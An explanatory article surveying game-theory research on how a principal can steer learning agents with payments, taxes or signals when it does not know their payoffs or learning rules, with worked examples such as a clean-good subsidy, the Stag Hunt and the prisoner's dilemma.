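# Intervening in a game without knowing the other agent's objective or learning rule

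## What is the principal trying to do, and what does it not know?

In game theory and economics, a principal is a party that wants another party, the agent, to act in a certain way. Research papers also call the principal a mediator, designer, planner or leader. The principal can change what the agent earns or knows, but it cannot choose the agent's action. Tax authorities are principals to households, tutors to students, and online platforms to their users. Textbook models usually assume that the principal knows the agent's preferences, or at least how likely each kind of preference is. Real principals often don't know even that. They also may not know how the agent learns from experience, and every attempt to find out has some downside for them.

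### The set-up

Play runs over rounds $t = 1, \dots, T$. In each round the agent picks an action $a$ from a fixed list, and the action has a base reward $r(a)$, which is what the agent gets from it before anybody interferes. The principal's intervention is an amount $r'_t(a)$ on top. In the notation of Banerjee, Phade and colleagues (2023), in *MERMAIDE*, the agent then experiences

$$\tilde r_t(a) = r(a) + r'_t(a).$$

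The agent's learning rule is the procedure that turns these experiences into its next choice. The principal has a preferred action $a^*$ and wants to make

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(b_t - \alpha c_t\right)$$

as large as possible. Here $b_t$ is its benefit in round $t$ (1 if the agent took $a^*$ and 0 otherwise), $c_t$ is what the intervention cost it, and the weight $\alpha > 0$ sets how much the cost matters. As Banerjee and colleagues point out, the problem is trivial if intervening is free, because the principal can attach an enormous reward to $a^*$ and leave it there.

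Steering means using interventions over time to bring agents to a chosen outcome. Papers differ on how to score it. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) scores only the agents' state after the last round and subtracts the total cost of steering. It defines the steering gap as the shortfall from the best attainable end state. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) uses the directness gap, which measures how far play averaged over all rounds is from the target.

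### A subsidy for the clean good

A consumer buys one good each week. The dirty good is worth 0.7 to her and the clean one 0.3, so without intervention she buys the dirty one. The government wants her to buy the clean one. This example is adapted from MERMAIDE, a system that trains a principal on simulated agents before it interacts with new ones.

A government that knows both numbers can get her to switch to the clean good with any subsidy above the gap of 0.4. A subsidy of 0.41 makes the clean good worth 0.71 to her. A tax of 0.41 on the dirty good works equally well. In some of their experiments, Banerjee and colleagues add an amount to the wanted action and subtract the same amount from every other one. Here a little over 0.2 is enough, since both goods are worth 0.5 to her when the amount is exactly 0.2. If a clean purchase is worth 1 to the government and $\alpha = 1$, the 0.41 subsidy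 leaves it with 0.59 a week instead of nothing.

### Best responses and equilibria

The consumer who switches at 0.41 is playing a best response, the action that gives her the highest payoff given what everybody else does. When one party moves first and the other sees the move and best-responds, economists call it leader-follower or Stackelberg play. The leader picks the move that leaves it best off after the follower responds. Suppose the government has only one intervention, which adds 1 to the clean good, takes 1 off the dirty good and costs the government 0.75. The consumer now gets 1.3 from clean and −0.3 from dirty, so she buys clean. The government is left with 0.25, which is better than zero, so it intervenes. If the consumer cannot see the move and goes by the average she has had from each good, the government can intervene less often. Intervening in a share $q$ of the weeks makes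 clean worth $0.3 + q$ and dirty $0.7 - q$ on average, so she buys clean if the government intervenes in more than one week in five.

With several agents, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the Stag Hunt, in which two players get 5 each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather. If they split, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. Both hunting is an equilibrium because a player who switches drops from 5 to 4, and both gathering is an equilibrium because a player who switches drops from 2 to 0. Learners can easily settle in the worse equilibrium, as they do from three of four marked starting points in a version of the game that Zhang, Farina and colleagues plot. A principal can help by steering them to the better one. Since that outcome holds by itself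 once reached, the principal's average payment can shrink to zero over time.

In a correlated equilibrium, each agent also receives a signal, a message it can base its action on, and does best by following it. For example, two drivers meet at a crossroads. Waiting is worth 0, driving through while the other waits is worth 1, and a collision is worth −10. A traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each is equally likely to get green. Both obey, because the driver with red would crash by moving and the driver with green would get 0 instead of 1 by waiting. Without the light, an equilibrium either favours the same driver every time or leaves some risk of a collision.

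### Agents that learn

An agent can only best-respond if it knows what its actions pay, and many agents find that out by acting. The usual yardstick for them is regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what its best single fixed action would have earned over the same rounds:

$$R(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t(a_t).$$

Under a steady subsidy of 0.5, the clean good is worth 0.8. A consumer who takes 20 weeks to switch to it loses 0.1 in each of those weeks, for a total regret of 20 × 0.1 = 2. The average regret is then 0.02 a week after 100 weeks and 0.002 a week after 1,000. A no-regret learner is any agent whose average regret goes to zero over time, whatever its learning rule.

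A no-regret learner can still make many suboptimal purchases. According to *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), typical no-regret algorithms keep total regret over $T$ rounds below a constant times $\sqrt{T}$. If the constant is 1, the bound over 10,000 weeks is 100. Under the 0.41 subsidy, each dirty purchase adds only 0.01 to the consumer's regret, so she could buy dirty every week and stay within the bound. Under a subsidy of 0.5, she could do so in at most 1,000 weeks. The smallest subsidy that moves a best-responder may therefore not change a no-regret learner's purchases at all during that period.

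Often the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took. This is the bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and it forces a choice between trying things out and sticking with what has paid best so far. Two common rules appear throughout the literature:

- An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action with the best average so far, except that with a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks at random.
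- An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner gives each action a bonus for being little tried. It takes the action with the highest $\tilde\mu_a + \beta\sqrt{\log t / n_a}$, where $\tilde\mu_a$ is the average reward from $a$ so far, $n_a$ the number of times it has tried $a$, and $\beta$ a constant that sets how much it explores.

If a UCB consumer with $\beta$ = 0.5 has bought dirty 90 times and clean 10 times, the bonuses are about 0.11 for dirty and 0.34 for clean. The scores are 0.81 and 0.64, so she buys dirty again.

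### How ignorance breaks the subsidy

The principal may not know the agent's payoffs. Suppose the government does not know that the gap is 0.4. If the gap is really 0.6, an offer of 0.41 changes nothing. If it is 0.1, the offer works, but the government overpays by 0.3 every week. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) studies this case, in which the agent knows its own rewards but the principal does not, so the principal cannot be sure in advance which action an incentive will produce.

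An agent's behaviour can reveal at most the differences between its payoffs for different actions. A consumer with values of 0.9 and 0.5 prefers dirty goods by 0.4, as does one with values of 0.7 and 0.3, so no subsidy will tell them apart. Two games are strategically equivalent when every agent's payoff differences between its own actions are the same in both. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ask the principal to learn a game only up to that equivalence, which is all it needs to set a subsidy. With several agents, the principal has many more differences to learn, because each depends on what the other agents do. In the Stag Hunt, for example, the payoff for hunting is 1 higher than for gathering if the partner hunts, and 2 lower if the partner gathers.

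**The learning rule.** Suppose now that the government knows the gap exactly, but the consumer is an epsilon-greedy learner with $\epsilon$ = 0.1 who notices a subsidy only when she buys the good. She has already bought the clean good ten times, with a payoff of 0.3 each time. A subsidy of 0.41 raises the payoff to 0.71, but because her average includes the earlier purchases, it takes more than 400 subsidised purchases to exceed 0.7. Until then she buys the clean good only when she picks it at random, which happens one week in twenty, so the switch takes about 8,000 weeks. With a subsidy of 0.6, she needs just over 20 purchases, or about 400 weeks. A consumer who reads the price tag and best-responds would switch at once in either case.

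A principal cannot identify a learner's rule by counting how often it strays from its best action. Banerjee and colleagues tuned UCB and epsilon-greedy agents to stray equally often without intervention, 33 times in 200 rounds at the mildest setting. The UCB agents strayed mostly in the early rounds, while the epsilon-greedy agents strayed evenly throughout, and this difference matters a good deal to a principal deciding when to intervene.

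*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) discusses an earlier model in which an agent that doesn't know its expected rewards can imitate one that does, provided that both sides run particular algorithms with particular parameters. In practice, neither side can usually enforce this on the other, so most authors assume something weaker about the agent, though they disagree about what. The no-regret assumption covers many algorithms, but Huang and colleagues doubt that it fits people, because keeping regret low typically requires processing one's whole history and people rely heavily on recent experience. Their agents update from only the current strategy and current rewards, and their principal has a finite list of candidate rules that includes the true one. Assuming such a list is strong in a different way, and neither model is a special case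 of the other.

**The strategy behind the action.** Agents often randomise, and a probability distribution over actions is called a mixed strategy. The government sees each purchase but not the probability behind it. One clean purchase in the first subsidised week may mean that the consumer has switched, or that she chose it by chance. If she buys clean half the time, 100 purchases will usually include between 40 and 60 clean ones, so observing more purchases removes most of the uncertainty. Zhang, Chen and colleagues find that seeing actions instead of mixed strategies has only a minimal effect on their results.

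In games with several stages, the principal cannot learn what an agent would do at a stage it never reaches, however long the principal watches. Suppose the consumer first chooses between two shops, only one of which sells the clean good. If she never enters that shop, the principal never sees what she would buy there. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) addresses this harder case, in which the principal sees a single realised outcome in each round and does not know the payoffs either.

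**Whether the agent looks ahead.** A myopic agent takes the best action for the current round and ignores its effect on later interventions. Suppose the government raises the subsidy by 0.1 each week until the consumer buys clean, then holds it there for 100 weeks. A myopic consumer accepts at 0.5. A forward-looking consumer considers how her choice affects later subsidies, so she refuses at 0.5, gives up 0.1 that week, and collects an extra 0.1 in each of the 100 weeks after she accepts 0.6. The government pays more and misestimates the gap. Regret does not measure this effect, because it compares actions under the payments actually offered, not the payments that different behaviour would have led to. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies a forward-looking agent with private information and a principal that sees neither the agent's reward function nor its realised rewards, and that must learn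 even its own reward function from experience.

Few models leave everything open at once. The main ones with payments or other changes to the agents' rewards compare as follows:

| Work | Payoffs | Learning rule | What the principal sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Farina and colleagues | known | any no-regret rule | full strategies, or only the path of play |
| Huang and colleagues | known | one of a finite list | the agents' current strategies |
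| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | unknown | any no-regret rule | mixed strategies, or actions at little loss |
| Yorulmaz and Başar | unknown | any rule with no regret under each signal | one realised outcome per round |
| Banerjee and colleagues | unknown | unknown, after training on simulated learners | actions |

### Means and costs of intervening

Theorists study payments more than any other means of intervention, and they usually assume that payments cannot be negative. A negative payment is a tax or fine, which not every principal has the power to impose.

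Other principals have no money to give and influence agents through signals. Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, describe a recommendation platform that can only suggest actions to a stream of users. Trying an unproven option benefits the platform, because it will serve many more people, but not the user who tries it. Such a principal depends on knowing things that the agent does not. According to *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026), if agents also have outside information that the principal is unaware of, the principal can no longer certify that following its recommendation is in the agent's interest.

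A principal may also be able to influence the agent only through its own moves in the game, like a firm that sets its output knowing that a rival will respond. Such a principal cannot learn the agent's payoffs unless it knows how the agent learns or some regularity condition holds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues credit payments with allowing a principal to learn these payoffs.

The best scheme also depends on how the principal counts cost. If it counts the sum paid, 100 weeks at 0.41 cost 41. A total budget caps that sum, and a per-round budget caps the payment in any one week. If each intervention carries a fixed charge, as when a tax change needs new legislation, large, infrequent interventions are better than small, steady ones. A subsidy of 2.1 every fifth week costs about the same money as 0.41 every week and incurs a fifth of the charges. It keeps a consumer who goes by averages buying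 clean, at 0.72 a week. A consumer who goes by the current price buys clean only in the subsidised weeks, so the better scheme again depends on a learning rule that the government may not know.

The principal may also get few trials. A government, for example, cannot rerun last year with the same households under a different tax. Banerjee and colleagues give their principal at most one practice run with each new agent, and Huang and colleagues allow a single run with the real agents after unlimited practice in simulators. The principal also wants to use few rounds, though for learning payoffs, Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that the minimum number of rounds and the minimum total payment are roughly proportional when the number of agents is fixed. Interventions can also do harm that isn't counted in the payments. Banerjee and colleagues mention the economic harm from a badly calibrated tax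 and a tutor whose curriculum turns out too hard or too easy for the student.

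## How much must the principal spend when it knows the payoffs?

Suppose the principal knows every agent's payoffs but not how the agents learn, except that their regret stays below some bound. Its spending in this case is a benchmark for the harder ones, where it also has to pay to learn the payoffs. How much it must spend depends mostly on the outcome it wants. The average payment can fall towards zero if that outcome is an equilibrium, but otherwise a principal that can only add to rewards has to keep paying for as long as it wants the behaviour.

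### Promises that never come due

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies a principal that cannot change the rules of a game, forbid an action or fine anyone. It can only promise non-negative payments that depend on what the agents do, and the agents trust it to pay. One action dominates another if it is never worse, whatever the others do, and sometimes better. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that no agent takes a dominated action.

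In one example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. Sharing halves the payoff, to 3 each on fast or 2 each on slow. The principal wants the agents to split up, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. Agent 1 now does better with fast whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4 if agent 2 chooses fast, 6 against 2 if it chooses slow). Agent 2 likewise does better with slow (4 against 3 if agent 1 chooses fast, 12 against 6 if it chooses slow). The agents therefore split up, and the principal owes nothing because neither condition for payment is met.

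The same method works in the Stag Hunt. The principal promises to pay each player 2 for hunting if the partner gathers. A player whose partner gathers then gets 2 from either hunting or gathering, and a player whose partner hunts gets 5 from hunting and 4 from gathering. Hunting dominates gathering, so both players hunt and the principal pays nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz call a scheme a *k*-implementation if the principal never has to pay out more than $k$ when agents avoid dominated actions. For a single target outcome $z$, the lowest possible $k$ is

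$$k(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i}\big(U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z)\big),$$

where $U_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff and $z_{-i}$ is what the target prescribes for everybody else. In words, the price is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone. The proof is short. Paying an agent for anything other than its target action only makes the target harder to reach, so the principal promises nothing there. For the target action, it must promise enough to cover the agent's best deviation against every combination of the others' actions, but only the promise at $z$ itself comes due. In a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by deviating alone, so the price is zero. Conversely, any outcome with a price of zero is a Nash equilibrium.

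This sum is easy to compute. But if the principal would accept any outcome from a larger set, deciding whether a given $k$ is enough is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. It is also unsettled whether one can always check a proposed scheme quickly. An earlier paper claimed that one can, but *Game Implementation* (2022) points out that nobody had published a proof.

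### A small bonus for learners

Agents that learn by regret may ignore these promises. In the Stag Hunt with a promise of 2, a player whose partner always gathers gets 2 from gathering and would get 2 from hunting. Both can gather for ever with no regret at all. Zhang, Farina and colleagues break the tie with a small bonus $\alpha$ for the target action (in this section $\alpha$ is the size of that bonus, no longer the weight on cost). They scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and in each round agent $i$ receives

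$$p_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \text{ does not play its target action,} \\ \alpha & \text{if every agent plays its target action,} \\ 1 + \alpha & \text{if } i \text{ does and some other agent does not.} \end{cases}$$

If others deviate, the extra 1 outweighs anything the agent could gain by deviating too. If nobody else deviates, the agent gains nothing by deviating because the target is an equilibrium. The target action is therefore better by at least $\alpha$ in every round.

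This limits how often learners can stray. If each agent's total regret is at most $R(T)$, and each deviation adds at least $\alpha$ to it, then all $n$ agents together deviate in at most a share $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the rounds, where

$$\varepsilon = \frac{4nR(T)}{T}.$$

The 4 appears because Zhang, Farina and colleagues divide regret by the range of the agent's payoffs, including payments, and that range is at most 3 here.

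An agent collects at most $\alpha$ in every round, plus 1 in rounds when somebody else has deviated, so its average payment is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon/\alpha$. The steering gap is the difference between how often an outcome occurred and how often the principal wanted it, summed over all outcomes. Each off-target round counts twice, once as a missing target outcome and once as an extra occurrence of another outcome, so the gap is at most $2\varepsilon/\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ reduces deviations but means a larger bonus to pay, and the payment bound is lowest at $\alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The average payment and the steering gap are then both at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

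For two agents with $R(T) = \sqrt{T}$, $\varepsilon$ is $8/\sqrt{T}$, which gives these bounds:

| Rounds | Bonus $\alpha$ | Average payment per agent, at most | Total payment per agent, at most | Rounds off target, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 5,700 | 28% |
| 1 million | 0.089 | 0.18 | 179,000 | 8.9% |
| 100 million | 0.028 | 0.057 | 5.7 million | 2.8% |

The principal's average payment per round falls as $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, while its total payment grows as $T^{3/4}$. Over 100 times as many rounds, the principal pays up to about 32 times as much. These are worst-case figures, and Zhang, Farina and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants.

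The payment rule depends on the agents' payoffs only through their range, but the principal needs the payoffs themselves to find an equilibrium worth aiming at. It also needs $R(T)$ to set the bonus, which is arguably more demanding because $R(T)$ is a property of the learning rule. If the principal underestimates $R(T)$, it sets the bonus too low and the agents may ignore it for a long time, just as the consumer can keep buying dirty under a subsidy of 0.41.

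So far, the target has been a fixed action for each agent. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that payments alone cannot always steer agents to an equilibrium in which they randomise. In their example, two agents get 1 each for choosing the same action and −1 each for choosing differently, and the principal wants both to randomise evenly. If the agents play a non-random equilibrium whenever one exists, they will settle on the same action. To prevent that, the principal has to offer substantial payments at outcomes that the agents then reach, so its average payment does not shrink to zero. The principal can solve this problem by also sending each agent a signal that recommends an action, as a traffic light does for drivers. "Follow the recommendation" then becomes a fixed action in an enlarged game, and the same bonuses apply. This lets the principal steer agents to any correlated equilibrium,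 at the same rate in $T$ but with larger constants.

The principal can also start steering before it knows which equilibrium is best. Zhang, Farina and colleagues give a version in which the principal sees the agents' full strategies and computes the best equilibrium while steering. The average payment and the gap then fall more slowly, as $T^{-1/6}$.

### Why no fixed total budget is enough

The total in the table keeps growing, and some growth is unavoidable. A game with two agents shows why. Each agent chooses A or B. Both get 1 if they both choose B, ½ if they both choose A, and 0 if they differ. The principal wants both to choose B and has a total budget of $K$. It announces its payments for each round before the agents choose.

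Suppose that for the first $K^2$ rounds, the agents play any equilibrium of the game with that round's payments added. After that, they both play A whenever doing so is an equilibrium given the payments on offer. When it is not, the principal must have offered some agent more than ½ to switch to B alone. In that round, that agent plays B and collects the money while the other plays A. This can happen fewer than $2K$ times before the budget runs out, so both agents play A in all but about $K^2 + 2K$ rounds. A budget of 100 affects at most 10,200 rounds, however long the game lasts.

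These agents still count as no-regret learners. They have no regret in rounds where they play an equilibrium, and each round where they collect adds at most 1 to the scaled regret, for a total below $2K$. They start collecting only after round $K^2$, so their regret after $T$ rounds is always below $2\sqrt{T}$. This bound doesn't depend on $K$, so a larger budget does not help.

Few real agents would coordinate this well to drain a budget, but the no-regret assumption allows it, so a principal that assumes nothing more about the learning rule needs a growing budget. If the agents merely avoided dominated actions, a promise of ½ for playing B while the other plays A would be enough, and the principal would never have to pay it.

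### Games with several stages

In the scheme for simultaneous games, no single payment exceeds $1 + \alpha$, so a constant per-round budget is enough. In games with several stages, whether a constant budget is enough depends on what the principal sees. It is enough if the principal sees each agent's whole strategy, including what the agent would have done at stages that play did not reach. Zhang, Farina and colleagues pay each agent the bonus plus compensation for the others' deviations, and never need more than 3 in a round. The bound on the gap and the payments becomes $3|Z|\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $|Z|$ is the number of ways the game can end. Even with two agents and only ten endings, the bound after a million rounds is 2.7, which is useless because the gap can never exceed 2.

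If the principal sees only the path that play took, no constant cap works for every game. The counterexample is a Stag Hunt for $n$ agents. In each round, chance picks one of $n + 1$ equally likely situations. In $n$ of them, one agent chooses alone and gets ½ for hare and nothing for stag. In the remaining one, the agents choose in turn, starting with a random agent. Each gets 1 if all play stag, but as soon as one plays hare, the round ends and nobody gets anything. An agent cannot tell which situation it is in. All playing stag and all playing hare are both equilibria.

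If everybody plays hare, an agent that switches to stag loses ½ when it chooses alone and gains nothing in the joint hunt. The principal could pay it ½ for playing stag alone, but agents also do this at the target, so the payments would never stop. The principal could instead pay an agent that opens the joint hunt with stag and sees the next agent play hare. That never happens at the target, so these payments would fade. However, an agent opens the joint hunt only $1/n$ as often as it chooses alone, so each payment must be at least $n/2$ to make up for the lost ½. With 20 agents that is 10, in a game where no reward exceeds 1. For large enough $n$, the required payment exceeds any fixed cap, even if the agents have no regret at all. This problem does not arise in simultaneous games, because the principal sees everybody's action in every round.

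Steering becomes possible again if the cap on payments can grow with the number of rounds, $T$. The principal pays every player a small bonus when all of them keep to the target. When some deviate, it pays a large sum to those who did not. If regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the large sum grows as $T^{1/8}$ and the bound on the average payment falls only as $T^{-1/8}$. In a game with ten endings, the principal may still be paying 0.8 a round on average, and up to 200 at once, after a trillion rounds.

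Simulated agents were far easier to steer. Zhang, Farina and colleagues tried the method on three-player poker, a smuggling game with bribes, a small version of Battleship and a ridesharing game. All the agents used CFR+, an established algorithm for learning games such as poker. The principal kept a fixed cap and adjusted the bonus to the gap it observed. In most cases, a cap of 8 or less brought the agents exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds. Higher caps worked faster and cost more. Because every agent used CFR+, the experiments cannot show how much a principal would need to spend with other learning rules.

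### Targets that are not equilibria

The consumer who prefers the dirty good gains 0.4 by switching back to it, so buying clean is not an equilibrium. Regret then limits how little the government can pay. Suppose she buys clean in $N$ of $T$ weeks. If she had always bought dirty, she would have earned at least $0.7T$. She actually earned $0.3N + 0.7(T - N)$ plus the subsidies. Her regret is at least the difference, and it cannot exceed $R(T)$, so

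$$\text{total subsidies} \geq 0.4N - R(T).$$

If her regret bound is 100 and she buys clean in all 10,000 weeks, she must have received at least 3,900, compared with 4,000 from a constant subsidy of 0.4. Slow learning can therefore save the government at most 100, and it must keep paying about 0.4 a week indefinitely. The government may still consider the purchases worth the money, and this trade-off matters again when the principal looks for the best outcome without knowing the payoffs.

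This bound assumes that payments are non-negative. Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, let the principal lower payoffs as well as raise them. The principal pays only for changes to payoffs that agents actually receive, so it can induce almost any outcome at an average cost that approaches zero. A tax of 0.5 on the dirty good gives the clean one the same advantage of 0.1 as a subsidy of 0.5, so with a regret bound of 100 the consumer again buys dirty at most 1,000 times in 10,000 weeks. Even if the tax counts as a cost to the government, the total is at most 500, compared with 3,900 for subsidies.

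With several agents, the principal leaves payoffs at the target unchanged. It changes the other payoffs so that each agent's target action beats that agent's alternatives by a fixed margin, whatever the other agents do. The number of deviations is then at most proportional to the regret, and the principal pays only when an agent deviates. If regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the total cost grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Zhang, Farina and colleagues get $T^{3/4}$ because their principal pays for the margin in every round, including rounds when every agent plays the target action.

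The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. In Ma and colleagues' version, two prisoners lose 2 each if both stay silent and 4 each if both confess. If only one confesses, he loses 1 and the other loses 5. Each can save 1 by confessing while the other stays silent, so by Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, the principal must pay a total of 2 per round to keep both silent. Ma and colleagues instead raise a lone confessor's loss from 1 to 2.5 and lower the silent prisoner's from 5 to 1.5. Each prisoner now does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, and the principal changes no payoffs when both are silent.

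They tested the method on four games, with agents that learn by EXP3.P, a standard no-regret algorithm for the bandit problem. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Game | Target | On target, 10,000 rounds | On target, 10 million rounds | Cost per round, 10,000 rounds | Cost per round, 10 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | both stay silent | 85% | 99% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
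| Volunteer's dilemma, three agents | all volunteer | 60% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Shared pasture, two farmers | ten sheep each | 41% | 98% | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | rock against paper | 34% | 88% | 1.7 | 0.40 |

In the last game, the principal wants the player with rock to lose every time. The method as described doesn't work here, because losing already gives the worst payoff the game allows, so the principal cannot make the player's other actions worse. Ma and colleagues therefore start from a game in which the target is clearly better for both players and gradually move every payoff towards what the player gets at the target. The advantage of the target action shrinks, but slowly enough that its sum over time outgrows the players' regret. The total cost grows as $T^{3/4}$. By the end, the player with rock loses nearly as much whatever he does, so he has little regret about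 playing rock. An agent can therefore have low regret and still do badly, and Ma and colleagues note that a malicious principal could use the method as well as a benevolent one.

These low costs depend heavily on which payoff changes the principal pays for. Ma and colleagues mention an alternative in which it pays for every payoff it changes, including those that no agent encounters, so keeping the fixed redesign in force would cost the same in every round. A government that has to legislate for each tax may be in that position. The principal also needs the power to make people worse off, and the agents in the model cannot leave the game.

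### Fixed budgets for offers

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies what a principal can achieve with a fixed budget. A single agent acts in a Markov decision process, a model in which each action gives a reward and influences which state comes next. The principal attaches non-negative bonuses to actions in particular states, and the bonuses may add up to at most $B$. The agent knows the whole process and picks the plan that is best for it with the bonuses included, so there is no uncertainty about how it learns.

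The budget limits what the principal offers, whether or not the agent collects it. This is much stricter than a limit on payments. In the Stag Hunt, the two promises of 2 cost nothing when both players hunt, but they would use up 4 under a cap on offers. Ben-Porat and colleagues say their methods also work if the limit applies to payments instead.

With a fixed budget, a little more money can change everything or nothing. If the consumer's gap is 0.4, a budget of 0.39 for the weekly subsidy buys the government nothing. The harder part is choosing where to spend. Suppose the agent ends up in one of three states with equal probability. In each state it has an action that the principal wants and the agent dislikes:

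- In state 1 the action costs the agent 0.6 and is worth 0.8 to the principal.
- In states 2 and 3 it costs the agent 0.5 and is worth 0.6 to the principal.

With a budget of 1, the principal can afford either state 1 alone or states 2 and 3 together. States 2 and 3 are the better choice, with an expected value of 0.4 against 0.27, even though state 1 offers the most value for money. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Since knapsack is NP-hard, so is the principal's problem, even though the principal knows everything about the agent.

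Ben-Porat and colleagues find good approximations for two kinds of process. In the first, every state can be reached in only one way, so the states form a tree, though chance may still affect which branch the agent takes. The cheapest bonuses for any plan leave the agent as well off as it was without them, so the bonus needed to change one action is the difference between what the agent expects from its usual action and from the new one. It doesn't depend on the bonuses further down the tree. Their algorithm uses this fact and works backwards from the ends of the tree, trying every action at each state and every way of dividing the remaining budget among the branches. If it may overspend by a small percentage, it does at least as well as the best scheme within the original budget. Halving the permitted overspend makes the algorithm take roughly eight times as long.

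In processes without chance, a state may have several routes leading to it, so this division of the budget no longer works. But the principal can still induce a plan exactly when it gives the agent at most $B$ less than the agent's favourite plan. In one example, the agent's favourite path gives the agent 8 and the principal 2. A second path gives them 7 and 3.5, and a third gives them 6 and 5. The principal needs a budget of 1 to induce the second path and 2 to induce the third. The algorithm rounds rewards to multiples of a small unit and discards any path that is worse for both sides than another. Over $H$ steps, rounding reduces the principal's reward by at most $H$ of these units and requires at most $H$ units of extra budget.

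### Payments by the players themselves

The money can also come from one of the players. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, study players who use no-regret learning agents and decide, before play starts, what their own agent will pay the others after each outcome. In one prisoner's dilemma, both agents learn to defect and get ⅓ each. If player 1's agent offers slightly more than ⅓ for cooperation, player 2's agent learns to cooperate, and player 1 is left with almost 1⅔. Player 2 gains slightly too. They show that payments leave both players better off in many two-player games, but a third party may lose. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the bidder with the highest value can pay the others a tiny amount to bid zero. This bidder also promises them a large sum if its own agent bids anything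 but its true value. It never has to pay that sum, as with the promises of Monderer and Tennenholtz, but the promise makes its agent's bid predictable. Nobody can gain more than a negligible amount by changing these arrangements, and the auctioneer's revenue falls to zero. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, suppose one bidder values the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. Without payments, the first gains 0.5 per auction and the second gains nothing. If the first pays the second 0.25 whenever the second bids zero, the first gains about 0.56 and the second about 0.25.

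## What can be learned about the agent by watching it?

A principal that does not know the agent's payoffs can start by watching the agent, without making any payments. Watching usually only narrows the payoffs to a range, whose width depends on what the principal assumes about how the agent chooses. The strongest common assumption is that the agent never makes a mistake.

### Purchases by a consumer who never errs

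Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what consumers value from what they buy. The classic question is whether a consumer's purchases can be explained by any utility function, which assigns a value to each bundle of goods. Predicting new purchases is harder. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, cite a proof by Beigman and Vohra that if the utility function can be anything that increases with quantity, no finite number of purchases guarantees useful predictions. An observer therefore has to assume something more about the function's shape.

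Zadimoghaddam and Roth assume that each good has a fixed value per unit. Every day the consumer faces new prices and a new budget, and she can buy up to one unit of each good. She does best by buying the goods with the highest value per unit of money first. If she buys more of the dirty good than of the clean one on a day when dirty costs twice as much, dirty must be worth at least twice as much to her. If she buys more of the clean good on a day when dirty costs three times as much, dirty is worth at most three times as much. The observer can then tell which good she will buy first whenever dirty costs less than twice as much as clean or more than three times as much. The observer never learns the two values, only bounds on their ratio. For the consumer in the earlier examples, that ratio is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3.

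With $n$ goods and a permitted error rate of $\delta$, this method needs a number of observations proportional to $n^2 \ln(n^2/\delta)/\delta$. For 10 goods and an error rate of 5%, that is about 15,000 days times a constant. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) reduces the requirement to a number proportional to $n/\delta$, or 200 days times a constant in the same example. It also shows that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

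A single mistake by the agent can break the simple version of this inference. Suppose the consumer is an epsilon-greedy learner who picks the clean good on a day when both goods cost the same. The observer would conclude that clean is worth at least as much as dirty. This contradicts the earlier finding that dirty is worth at least twice as much, so no pair of values fits the data. Balcan and colleagues extend their method to models that fit imperfectly, but the observer still needs a model that is roughly right.

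### Games in equilibrium

With several agents, the corresponding problem is called inverse game theory. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, assume that the observer knows the agents' joint behaviour and that this behaviour is a correlated equilibrium. If $p$ is the probability of each combination of actions, then for every action $a$ of agent $i$ and every alternative $b$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a, a_{-i}) - u_i(b, a_{-i})\big] \ge 0.$$

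In words, an agent who receives the signal to play $a$ cannot expect to gain by playing $b$ instead. The observer knows $p$, so each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown payoffs $u_i$, and standard software can find payoffs that satisfy all of them. This is easier than computing a Nash equilibrium from payoffs, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show how to quickly find payoffs that fit a given equilibrium, even in large games, as long as a few parameters describe each agent's payoffs.

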